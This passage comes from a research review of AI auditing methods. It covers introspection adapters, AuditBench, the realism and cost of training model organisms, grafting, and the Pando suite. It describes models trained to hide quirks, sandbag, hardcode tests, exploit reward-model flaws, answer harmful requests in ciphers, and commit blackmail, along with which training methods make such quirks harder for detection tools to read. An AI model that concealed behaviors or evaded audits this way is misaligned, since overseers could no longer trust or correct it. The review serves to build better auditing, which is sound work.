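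Some organisms never showed their quirk in testing, especially those with rare quirks on Qwen3-14B. To test whether including these did any harm, Shenoy and colleagues trained three adapters both with and without them, and found no significant difference. This may be because fine-tuning left enough of a trace in the weights for the adapter to use, even though the quirk didn't appear on the test prompts.

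Someone building introspection adapters may therefore be able to skip much of the checking. Skipping it would be risky when training an investigator agent that works through conversation, because the agent can't find a quirk that never appears.

Extra organisms can still help. Boëlle and colleagues applied their weight averaging to pairs of the 520 Qwen organisms and had a language model combine each pair's descriptions, which gave them 16,778 additional training examples. Adding these examples raised the verbalization rate on AuditBench's Qwen organisms by 4.7 percentage points, to about 20%.

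Part of the gain seems to come from preventing memorization. Without merging, performance on AuditBench peaked at around 300 steps and then declined slightly. Randomly strengthening or weakening each organism's adapter also prevented the decline but didn't raise the peak, so the mixtures themselves must have helped. They helped least, by 0.36 points, on organisms that learned their quirks from documents and had KTO concealment training.

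The adapter may need relatively few organisms because much of the ability is already in the base model. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues got 68.9% of the full adapter's performance from a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. Adding one trained vector at layer 20 gave more than twice the success rate measured with no adapter. They think training mostly brings out information the organism already contains about itself.

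A small follow-up, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, presented as a poster in August 2026, raises the possibility of making an auditor without training it on organisms. It used a steering vector that other researchers had built to make Llama 70B play a spy. On a sample of Shenoy and colleagues' organisms, the vector matched the introspection adapter's detection rate, although nobody had trained it to report quirks. The follow-up didn't test the vector on AuditBench, where organisms have learned to conceal their behavior.

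These experiments suggest that, for introspection adapters, a large base model and at least five categories of organism matter more than having a hundred organisms in each category. An average of about 34 per category was enough on Llama. The experiments give less guidance on training other kinds of auditor, which can't rely on the organism's knowledge of itself.

### Transfer to organisms made in other ways

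Shenoy and colleagues gave AuditBench's investigator agent the introspection adapter as an extra tool. With the adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of audits of the Llama organisms, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. None of the organisms used to train the adapter had gone through AuditBench's concealment stage or learned a quirk from synthetic documents.

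The lead over other tools is less certain than these figures suggest, because the 53% comes from an earlier version of AuditBench. In the current paper, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, text completion with a helper model. A difference of one percentage point is within the likely sampling error. The two scores may also not be directly comparable, since Sheshadri and colleagues retrained half the organisms after finding the fault in their data. *LoRAcles*, which trains a model to read adapter weights, also reports the best performance on AuditBench.

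With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 organisms described their quirk correctly at least once. The agent's overall success rate was much lower, probably because it couldn't always tell the correct description from the invented ones. Better ways of sorting the answers might help more than additional organisms.

A harder test used the reward-model sycophant, which Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to exploit 52 supposed flaws in reward models. Over 100 questions, the organism's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors with the introspection adapter and 2 without it. One of the 16 was a behavior the organism had learned by generalizing, not through direct training.

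However, the organism's answers never mentioned the objective behind all 52 behaviors, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor would have learned about several odd habits without learning what connected them. This is a serious limitation if the audit is meant to find a hidden goal.

The adapter also helped detect an attack on fine-tuning services. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine organisms to give encrypted harmful answers to encrypted harmful requests while behaving normally in plain text. They taught each organism a cipher with 20,000 harmless samples, then trained it on 317 encrypted harmful ones. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. This method identified the behavior at least once for seven of the nine organisms.

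Those reports described a willingness to follow harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. During fine-tuning, the cipher's name had appeared only in user messages, which the organism never learned to produce. Diff Interpretation Tuning similarly failed to recover triggers.

The weakest result came from two sandbagging models that the UK AI Security Institute had built for an auditing game. Ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter trained on seven categories, 33.0% of their answers described the model as sandbagging in some way, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench organisms that don't sandbag. One such answer therefore raises the odds that a model is sandbagging by only a factor of about two.

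The details in those answers were usually wrong. The models tended to claim that they needed a password to answer certain questions correctly, which was the pattern in the adapter's own sandbagging data. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter might have responded to some unrelated similarity between the two sets of models. They also had no suitable benign models for comparison.

In all these tests, the behaviors were added to the base model on which the adapter had trained. Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether an adapter could report a quirk already in its base model, by training new introspection adapters on top of two AuditBench organisms. One organism had Contextual Optimism, the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers, and the other would hardcode test cases in programming tasks. The adapters reported these quirks in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when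 the quirks were added after adapter training. Even the lower rates are useful, because red-teaming without an adapter had found neither quirk. They are also more relevant to a developer who is auditing a finished model and has no clean earlier version.

### Invented reports

Shenoy and colleagues report a high false-positive rate. When they attached the adapter to a model without any of the trained quirks, it often described one from the training set. In one cipher audit, the first guess was that the model downplayed medical emergencies, which is a common false report. A later guess correctly described the model's uncritical compliance.

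In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the released Qwen adapter on seven models with hidden behaviors and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers matched the behavior. The hit rate averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. Overall, 59% of the answers described a distinctive behavior other than the one the researchers were looking for.

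The adapter's success was hard to predict from the behavior. It scored 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases into English answers and 0.00 on a model that switches entirely to French after a trigger. But the French-phrase model was one of Shenoy and colleagues' own organisms and was probably in the adapter's training set. For the French-switching model, at least 99% of the answers were confident reports of something else.

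An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell these two cases apart just by how confident the reports sound. As a possible remedy, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training about whether an organism had a particular behavior. The resulting adapter answered more than 90% of them correctly. An auditor could use such questions to check each report, and the extra training would cost little because it needs no new organisms.

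Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate reporting adapter for each model they audit, using that model's own fine-tuning data. Their method averaged a hit rate of 0.66 and produced invented reports in 29% of answers. It doesn't need a suite of organisms, but an outside auditor often won't have the fine-tuning data.

### One base model and one way of training

All the organisms in an introspection adapter's training set are adapters made by supervised training on the same base model. The AuditBench organisms, the reward-model sycophant and the cipher organisms are also adapters, and the tests on Llama all used the same Llama model as the training set. The results therefore show transfer to new behaviors and training data, but not to another base model.

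The experiments also don't test organisms made by full fine-tuning. Diff Interpretation Tuning did much worse on these organisms with Qwen but only slightly worse with Gemma. Running the same test on introspection adapters would show how much their performance depends on the structure of an adapter's weights.

Changes to the adapter recipe can also matter. Kutsyk and Zieliński retrained the French-phrase organism with a higher-rank, more strongly scaled adapter that covered 31 of the model's 40 layers, and the hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. Extending the new adapter to all 40 layers didn't help, so the rank or the scaling was probably responsible. The same change had no consistent effect on three other behaviors. A builder could vary the rank, scaling and learning rate across a suite at little extra cost, which might make the auditor less dependent on any one recipe.

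Planting behaviors on purpose may also make them easier for a model to report. To avoid this problem, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for their own purposes. They ran 1,523 safety prompts on each resulting model and labeled it safer, riskier or unchanged in each category of harm. They didn't have to make the organisms, but they had to generate and grade about 324,000 answers to get the labels.

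An ordinary introspection adapter trained on these labels did poorly on new models and new categories of harm. It chose the right label 47.0% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 43.6% on Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the training set's most common label would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. A redesigned adapter, which processes the fine-tuned changes separately from the base model's output, reached 56.3% and 51.9%. The experiment used only about a hundred models per base and a different task, so it isn't directly comparable with Shenoy and colleagues' suite. But it suggests that success on planted quirks may overstate how well an adapter would report the accidental side effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

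## The Model Organism Lottery and the price of realistic training

If a planted quirk is easier to find than an accidental one, an agent trained on a cheap suite may learn to spot signs of planting. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found strong traces of training in the activations of organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that, among organisms with equally strong quirks, some can be many times easier to read than others. The most realistic training method it tested costs roughly 60 times as much as the usual ones at about a billion parameters. Distilling one organism into another produced models that were at least as hard to read, for a few dollars each.

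### Traces of a narrow subject

Minder and colleagues examined 33 organisms built on seven base models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The rest came from other projects and included models trained on bad advice and models trained to keep a word secret. Their method, which Wang and colleagues borrowed, averages the difference between an organism's activations and its base model's over the openings of 10,000 web passages.

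When they translated this average difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position related to the training subject. When they added it to the organism's activations during a conversation, the organism wrote text much like its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice started promoting high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

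An agent running on GPT-5 got the word lists and the altered answers, and could send five messages to the organism and its base model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms and scored at least 4 out of 5 on detail for 30%. An agent that could only converse with the models identified the subject for 39% and reached that detail score for 1%, even with 50 messages. The first agent identified the subject for 82% when it had the activation data but could not send messages.

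The choice of base model made little difference to these scores. In a statistical model of the agent's grades, only Gemma 2 9B was slightly harder to read than the others. Adapters didn't cause the traces either. Most of the organisms were adapters, so Minder and colleagues retrained three small models on three of the false facts with full fine-tuning, and the traces became slightly stronger. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, relevant words showed up even without subtracting the base model. Paying for full fine-tuning therefore probably won't remove the traces.

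Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace when the researchers compared three chat models with their pretrained versions. The agent also did about as well as before when they compared some organisms with the pretrained model instead of the chat model, even though the difference then included all the chat training as well as the false fact. Brief, narrow training at the end evidently leaves a much stronger trace than the larger and more varied training before it.

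Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation *h* that lies along the average difference δ with the base model's value:

*h*′ = *P* *h*(base) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(organism), where *P* = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix *P* picks out the component along δ, and *I* − *P* keeps everything else. After this change, predictions of the training documents got worse on all three models tested. Predictions of ordinary web text got better on Qwen and Llama, as expected if the shift is overfitting. Gemma's didn't improve, possibly because its activations had moved so far that any replacement disrupted them.

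As a remedy, they tested mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one web passage for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. If the passages are as long as the documents, equal mixing would double the training tokens, which by the AuditBench estimates would raise the cost of a 70-billion-parameter document adapter from $23 to $46. The web text is free. But mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the apparent gain in realism may come from weakening the quirk.

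### Sixty-one organisms with matched quirks

A stronger quirk is usually easier to find, so a fair comparison of training methods needs quirks of equal strength. AuditBench didn't control for this, so part of the gap between its easiest and hardest organisms could come from differences in quirk strength.

Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. CakeBake organisms believe eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F. ItalianFood organisms favor Italian dishes when someone asks about food, and MilitarySubmarine organisms bring up submarines in discussions of military subjects. The researchers used full fine-tuning throughout and planted each quirk in seven ways:

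- Integrated training puts the quirk into the data of the model's original DPO stage and reruns that stage.
- Post-hoc training takes the finished chat model and trains it further, using DPO, transcripts or synthetic documents. Each of these has one version with only quirk data and another with an equal amount of unrelated data.

Combining three quirks, seven methods and two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake organisms with the training data in a different order, and 5 more use newly generated submarine data.

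The researchers measured how often each organism showed its quirk on prompts that should trigger it, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions had similar rates. On 435 fresh prompts, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The OLMo organisms showed the cake quirk in 23–31% of answers, the food quirk in 9–15% and the submarine quirk in 75–81%. On unrelated prompts, the organisms in the main results showed their quirks 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also had a model guess each organism's quirk from its ordinary answers alone. Its guesses were too accurate for the OLMo submarine organisms trained on documents, so the researchers left that group out of the main results.

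The amount of data needed to reach the same strength varied widely. For the OLMo submarine quirk, post-hoc DPO without mixing took 368 preference pairs, while the integrated version used about 7,000 submarine pairs in a set of 385,000. Integrated training can therefore cost more in data generation as well as in training.

### Rerunning the original post-training

Integrated training approximates what would have happened if the developer's own data had contained the quirk. It requires the original data and a checkpoint from just before the training stage that used it. Most developers publish neither, but OLMo's entire training pipeline is public.

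The original DPO stage has 378,301 preference pairs, and Szablewski and colleagues altered or added less than 2.5% of the total. For ItalianFood, a language model rewrote the preferred answers to existing food prompts. For MilitarySubmarine, they took military prompts from other datasets and had the model work submarines into the preferred answers. For CakeBake, they generated new pairs in which the preferred answer differed only by one false fact.

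Gemma's post-training data isn't public, so The Model Organism Lottery mixed the quirks into OLMo's DPO stage and ran it on top of the finished Gemma model. This stage is broad, but it doesn't reconstruct how Gemma was trained.

Each integrated run took about 4 hours on four H100s, which costs $64 at $4 per GPU-hour. The cost is this low because the models are small. If GPU time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same stage would take around 1,000 H100-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model, or about $4,000 per organism, though a well-tuned run could take less. Making 56 organisms this way would cost about $224,000, compared with $560 for training all of AuditBench's adapters.

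### Which organisms the white-box tools could read

The researchers tried four tools, all of which used the difference between the organism's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. Another model read its descriptions and guessed the quirk.
- Steering adds the average difference to the organism's activations while it writes, as in the earlier experiments, and a model guesses the quirk from the resulting text.
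- The logit lens converts the difference into probabilities for words. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100.
- The Jacobian lens does the same with a correction for how activations change from layer to layer.

Integrated organisms scored lowest or second-lowest with both the oracle and steering for essentially every quirk and base model. The oracle led to the right quirk 10.8% of the time for integrated organisms, compared with 41.1% across all trained organisms.

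Organisms with the same quirk can have widely different logit lens scores. The table gives these scores for the last layer of the OLMo submarine organisms.

| Training method | Answers with the quirk | Probability on quirk-related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
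| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The organism with the strongest quirk was the hardest to read, and the scores varied twentyfold. The integrated version had the highest logit-lens score on ItalianFood, at 0.024, but this exception may not mean much because it comes from a middle layer where the food scores were no higher than the noise.

No other method produced organisms that were consistently easy or hard to read, and the order changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Organisms trained on submarine data that a language model wrote from scratch were generally harder to read than those trained on adapted human prompts, even though the quirk was equally strong. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but "The Model Organism Lottery" tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to read in any case.

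Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it lowered the oracle's accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues' findings, but they let the quirk weaken as they added web text. Szablewski and colleagues kept training until the quirk was as strong as it was without mixing. For the mixed DPO version of the OLMo cake quirk, that took 13,504 pairs instead of 2,688. Half of those were about cakes, so the mixed organism was trained on two and a half times as much quirk data. The two papers also used different kinds of unrelated data, and about 36% of the dataset used for mixing in DPO and transcript training were duplicates.

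The tools also depended heavily on having an earlier checkpoint to compare with. For the submarine organism that scored 0.687, reading the activations without subtracting the earlier checkpoint's gave a score of about 0.00001. An auditor examining a commercial model usually has no such checkpoint, so an agent trained on a suite to use these differences could lose its best tool when it audits a real model.

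### Distilling one organism into another

Szablewski and colleagues made 96 further organisms by distillation. They had an existing organism (the teacher) answer prompts related to its quirk, then trained a clean model (the student) on the answers. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student with the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits even from unrelated text. They again matched the strength of the quirks.

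The students of trained organisms were much harder to read, and the teacher's own training mattered a great deal. The oracle's accuracy was:

| Organisms | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

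Students of cheap post-hoc DPO organisms were therefore about as hard to read as students of expensive integrated ones. The researchers ran the other tools on only some of the students and found similar trends.

One explanation they offer is that synthetic training data has an unnatural style, which affects the teacher. The student trains only on the teacher's ordinary answers, some of which contain the quirk. Dilution may also help, because nobody filtered the answers, so a student of an ItalianFood teacher trained mostly on normal food advice.

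Distillation doesn't always help. Six of the teachers were unmodified models with the quirk written into their instructions, and their students were relatively easy to read. Those results are hard to interpret because the prompted teachers often showed the quirk in unrelated conversations (up to 12.5% of the time), and some of their students were easy to identify from ordinary answers. Still, AuditBench's transcripts also came from a model with the quirk in its instructions. A builder who wants the benefit of distillation should probably train a DPO organism first and use it as the teacher.

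### Comparing the cost of the three routes

Post-hoc training took about half an hour on one A100. Distillation needs one such run for the teacher and another for the student, plus a few thousand answers from the teacher, which a model this small can generate in minutes. The table assumes $2 per A100-hour and $4 per H100-hour and excludes the cost of the language model that writes the quirk data.

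| Route | GPU time per organism | Cost | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc training | 0.5 A100-hours | $1 | A finished chat model |
| Rerunning the DPO stage | 16 H100-hours | $64 | The original data and an earlier checkpoint |
| Distillation from a post-hoc DPO organism | 1 A100-hour, plus sampling | $2–3 | Two different base models |

Szablewski and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 192 H100-hours and 62 A100-hours. That comes to about $890, or less than $6 per organism, and 86% of it is for the H100 time that integrated training required. Checking the organisms may well have cost more than making them, because each one answered 1,435 test prompts and a judge model graded every answer.

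Distillation also scales better. If an adapter is enough, training a 70-billion-parameter student on 6,000 conversations should cost about $7, the same as an AuditBench transcript adapter. Nobody has tested whether an adapter is enough, because all the students were full fine-tunes. A builder would also need a second large base model, or would have to find out whether a small teacher's answers are good enough for a large student. Distillation makes extra copies of a quirk cheap, but each new quirk still needs its own data and teacher.

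### Grafting

Synthetic documents would ideally go into a model's pretraining, before it learns to act as an assistant. The developer would then have to repeat all the later training for every organism. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a shortcut called grafting. They train an adapter on the pretrained checkpoint, then add its weight changes to the finished chat model:

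*W*(graft) = *W*(chat) + Δ = *W*(pretrained) + Δ + (*W*(chat) − *W*(pretrained))

Here Δ is what the adapter learned from the documents, and the term in parentheses is everything the developer's later training changed. The sum is the same as editing the pretrained model and then reapplying the old post-training changes. It takes one adapter run, so a grafted organism costs no more than an ordinary document-trained one. The same adapter can also go onto later checkpoints of the model.

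Nutter and colleagues tested this with four AuditBench quirks on Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found that ordinary document training makes a model worse at judging what is real, and they suspect it does this by disrupting the post-training that made the model coherent. After this training, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 1% for the original. The training also made the models' preferences less consistent. The original Llama scored 84.8 for consistency, while the ordinary organisms averaged 41.6 and the grafted ones 73.3.

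The drawback is that grafted organisms show a weaker quirk. On Llama, they averaged 42.5 on a 100-point measure of quirk strength, compared with 74.6 for ordinary organisms and 27.2 for the unmodified model. Concealment training, which also includes examples of the quirk, nearly closed the gap between grafted and ordinary organisms. Grafting also works better with documents than with conversations. An adapter trained on the pretrained model using conversations had almost no effect at normal strength, so the researchers had to multiply its changes by 2.5 to 3.

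They also compared grafting with the procedure it imitates by training Qwen3-14B on animal-welfare documents before a shortened post-training of 200,000 examples. The model trained this way was only 5 points more likely than a control to treat made-up things as real. Grafting avoided just 34% of the drift that ordinary document training caused. On grade-school math, though, the grafted model scored 65%, while the model given ordinary document training fell to 3%.

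A larger test shows a different mismatch. Another group had trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about good values midway through its training. After instruction tuning, the model committed blackmail 31.5% of the time in a scenario designed to tempt it, slightly less than the control's 37%. Grafting the same documents lowered the rate to 1.2%. The later training had removed most of the documents' effect, and a graft skips that training. Grafted organisms could therefore have stronger or simpler behaviors than models that acquired them early and then went through the rest of training.

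Grafting is thus a cheap way to limit damage to an organism, which matters if an agent could otherwise learn to recognize damaged models. The main experiments measure coherence and ability, so they don't show whether grafting also makes the quirk harder for auditing tools to detect. The adapter still trains on thousands of documents about one subject, so the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found may well survive the transfer. Running their method on the grafted AuditBench organisms would be a cheap way to check.

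### What reinforcement learning would add

Modern chat models usually also go through reinforcement learning, which could produce some of the failures that worry researchers most, such as exploiting flaws in a reward. Szablewski and colleagues changed only the DPO stage and say that quirks from other stages may leave different signatures.

Reinforcement learning costs more than training on transcripts because the model has to write its own training data. Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning run on math problems used about 320,000 answers. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, the model writes 320 million tokens and then trains on them. At the company's November 2026 prices for Qwen3-8B, that costs $192 for writing and $141 for training, or $333 in total. Training the same model on a typical set of 2,000 transcripts costs $1.32. The reinforcement learning run would cost about $3,100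 on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

These costs also recur for every organism. A builder can reuse one set of transcripts on several base models, but in reinforcement learning, the model being trained has to generate its own answers. Fifty-six organisms would cost about $19,000 at 8 billion parameters and $174,000 at 27 billion, not counting failed runs. Adapters don't reduce this much, because most of the money goes to generating text and passing it through the whole model. Training one organism per quirk this way and distilling it into others may be cheaper, but no one has checked whether the distilled models would keep whatever distinguishes organisms trained with reinforcement learning.

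### From one billion parameters to larger suites

The evidence is too narrow to show that larger suites such as AuditBench are misleading. The original results left many questions open even before researchers re-evaluated these organisms, a re-evaluation the next section describes.

Szablewski and colleagues say that their base models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviors. A model's activations may represent a fondness for submarines quite differently from a plan to underperform on tests. Many of the scores were also close to the noise, so a low score could mean that the tool works poorly on a model this small rather than that the quirk is well hidden. The ranking of the training methods changed between OLMo and Gemma, two base models of about the same size, so there is little reason to assume that integrated training would be the hardest to read at 70 billion parameters.

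The more general finding, that the training method strongly affects the score, does have support in larger models. Minder and colleagues found readable traces in the activations of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The training method also made a large difference on AuditBench's 70-billion-parameter organisms, though the quirks weren't matched in strength. So a success rate on a large suite is probably a poor estimate of the success rate on a real model, and a ranking of white-box tools might change with a different training method. Traces in the activations have less effect on the results of agents that only converse, but the training method can still affect those results, since AuditBench's best tool, plain text completion, worked mainly on organisms trained on documents.

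OLMo 3, which is also fully open, has a 32-billion-parameter version that could be used to test directly whether the gap found at one billion parameters persists in a larger model. If its DPO stage is about the same size as OLMo 2's, an integrated organism would cost around $2,000, and a post-hoc organism with the same quirk would cost a few dollars. A handful of matched pairs with safety-relevant quirks, including some distilled versions, would be enough for the test.

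## Pando, 720 two-billion-parameter organisms, and what retraining repaired

An organism can show its quirk reliably and still be a poor stand-in for an ordinary model if training has damaged its other abilities. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 organisms that cost about a dollar each and follow their hidden rules more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of them and found that they were worse at chat than their base model and reasoned in a recognizably different style. Retraining the same 80 with DPO repaired most of the damage without a larger adapter or base model.

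### A hidden rule for buying cars

Every Pando organism reads a description with ten fields and answers yes or no. In the car scenario, five fields are numbers, such as price and horsepower, and five have two possible values, such as new or used. In the other two scenarios, the question is whether to watch a movie or whether a request violates a policy. The answer depends on a decision tree, a series of nested tests on one to four of the fields. Zhong and colleagues generated 20 random trees for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three kinds of explanation.

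One of the simplest organisms recommends a car only if its fuel economy is below a threshold. An agent sees ten cars and the organism's decisions, writes a rule, and has another model apply that rule to 90 more cars. In this case, the four recommended cars got 25 to 30 miles per gallon and the six rejected cars got 35 to 59, so any threshold from 30 to 34 fits. The agent guessed 32 and predicted 97% of the other decisions correctly. Fuel economy is spread evenly from 10 to 60 in the data, so the guess was probably off by one or two miles per gallon.

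Deeper trees are much harder. On an organism whose rule used color, horsepower and drivetrain, the agent missed horsepower and got 75% right.

A third of the organisms trained on answers alone. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "no, because mpg > 32". The rest learned to give the right answer with a reason from a different decision tree that shares no fields with the real one, so an organism that decides by fuel economy might cite the car's color. Comparing the groups can show whether a white-box tool reveals anything an agent couldn't learn by asking the organism.

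### About a dollar per organism

The training data costs almost nothing. GPT-5.2 wrote about 1,000 sentence templates per scenario, and a program filled in random values and worked out each answer from the tree. At the prices used for AuditBench, the templates for all three scenarios would cost about $5. This method only works for quirks that a program can define. For a quirk such as flattery, a language model has to write every example.

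Each organism is a rank-8 adapter on Gemma 2 2B, trained on 100,000 examples of about 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. The base model has 2.6 billion parameters, so at four operations per parameter per token, training takes 1.04 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 at 40% utilization would finish in just over 4 minutes, for 29 cents. Training a model this small on four short examples at a time would probably leave much of the GPU idle, so a dollar is a safer estimate.

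About one attempt in ten fell short of 95% accuracy, and the researchers retrained those with a new random seed. The whole suite would cost roughly $800. Each adapter has about 1.6 million parameters, so all 720 fit in 2.3 GB.

The recipe adapts only the attention layers, although Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on these layers learn less well than adapters on the MLP layers. It still works here, probably because 100,000 examples are far more than a model needs to learn a rule about one to four fields.

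### Gradients help a little

The table shows how often the agent predicted new decisions correctly, averaged over all scenarios and depths.

| What the agent gets besides ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The organism's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
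| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Labeled features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the organism gives truthful explanations, asking it for one works best. When the explanation is missing or misleading, the two gradient methods add about 3 to 5 points. Both measure how strongly each field shifts the organism's answer toward yes or no. Relevance patching does this with a modified backward pass. None of the other white-box tools beat the agent with no tool by more than half a point.

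To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what each tool's scores depend on. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores mostly depended on which field was being scored, whether or not that field mattered to the decision.

A simple program did nearly as well as the best agents. It samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten known decisions, and predicts by a vote of the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns without examining the organism's internals. It has an advantage because its design uses the fact that the rule is a shallow tree. An agent trained on Pando could learn the same fact and raise its score without getting any better at interpreting models.

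### An agent that improves an agent

A suite this cheap also lets an AI agent run its own experiments. The researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve the agent that guesses the rules by changing its code and prompts. It tried 78 variants in 25.5 hours for about $600 in API fees, or $7.70 each.

It first tested each variant on four organisms, but switched to 40 after noticing that the same code could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next. The final variant scored 82.7% on car organisms, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. It also gained 1.4 points on the other scenarios and 0.8 on organisms with misleading explanations. Most of these gains are within the margin of error, though the agent clearly got better at naming the right fields.

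More than 45 attempts failed, including ones that used labeled features, attention weights and hidden states. The changes that helped were relevance patching, a list of candidate rules with one field each, and instructions to start simple and check the rule against every example. Some of these changes suit shallow trees in particular. In the example with color, horsepower and drivetrain, the agent stopped at two fields after being told to start simple. The test scenarios all use trees too, so gains on them don't show that the improved agent would do better on a suite like AuditBench.

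People stepped in 22 times, mostly to manage the process. After 21 experiments with little progress, they told Claude Code to try something more radical, and it came up with the candidate rules. They also stopped it from changing the inputs to probe the organism, because Pando fixes the ten examples in advance. Choosing what to ask next is a large part of an investigator agent's job, so Pando tests only some of the skills an auditor needs.

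### Measuring the damage

Wang and colleagues score each kind of damage on a scale where 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from its base model. For MMLU and MT-Bench, the score is the organism's result divided by the base model's, capped at 1. They score accuracy on medical questions the same way for their own clinical organisms. For traces in the activations, the score is 1 minus the share of decoded words that relate to the quirk.

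They also measure how natural the organism's reasoning is. The organism and its base model both solve grade-school math problems step by step. A judge model sees a few labeled solutions from each, then guesses which model wrote the solutions to 100 other problems. The researchers use only problems that both models got right, so the judge has to go by style. If it guesses correctly with frequency *d*, the score is

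2(1 − *d*), up to a maximum of 1.

A judge that does no better than chance gives a score of 1, and a judge that is always right gives 0.

The 80 Pando organisms tested came from the car scenario and had no explanation training. They averaged 85.7% of the base model's score on chat quality and 46.7% on naturalness of reasoning. The naturalness score means the judge picked the right model about 77% of the time. MMLU fell by about 3%, so a builder who checked only the hidden rule and MMLU would have missed most of the damage. Chat quality fell by about 10% with rules of depth one and 20% with the more complicated rules of depth four.

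In a sample of one organism per depth, those that had learned to give longer answers with faithful explanations were damaged about as much as those trained on one-word answers. The damage therefore doesn't seem to come from the short answers.

However, only 1.4% of the words decoded from the activations related to the training, even though each organism had read 100,000 car descriptions. This may be because the organisms only had to answer yes or no and never had to write about cars.

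### Repairing 80 organisms with DPO

Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 with DPO. They kept the base model, the hidden rules, the adapter's rank and layers, and the number of examples the same. They changed only the learning rate and DPO's constant β, and only for organisms that didn't reach 95% accuracy with the default settings. The defaults were enough for 63 organisms, and most of the other 17 had the deepest trees.

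| Share of the base model's score | Released organisms | Retrained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Chat quality | 85.7% | 94.1% |
| Naturalness of reasoning | 46.7% | 88.0% |

DPO takes about three times as much computation per example, because each training step has to process both answers and compare the model's probabilities with the base model's. A retrained organism would therefore cost around $3. The preference pairs should add no cost, since the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the other answer.

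### Scaling an adapter back

Once an adapter is finished, a builder can reduce the damage further by turning it down. Wang and colleagues average the organism's weights with the base model's, giving the organism a share *q*:

*W*(*q*) = (1 − *q*)*W* + *q*(*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*) = *W* + *q*(α/*r*)*BA*

The result is the same adapter with its scale multiplied by *q*. This requires no training or additional stored copy, so the only work is checking that the quirk survives.

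They tested this on their clinical suite, the three demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B. In one age-bias organism, the bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at full strength, but at 0.6 and below it was too weak to count. As *q* fell over its whole range, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and naturalness of reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1. Only part of that recovery is usable, because some of it came after the bias was too weak to count.

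The next table gives average scores for the organisms that reliably showed their bias. Each cell lists the scores for age, race and gender bias in that order, and the combined score averages all five measures.

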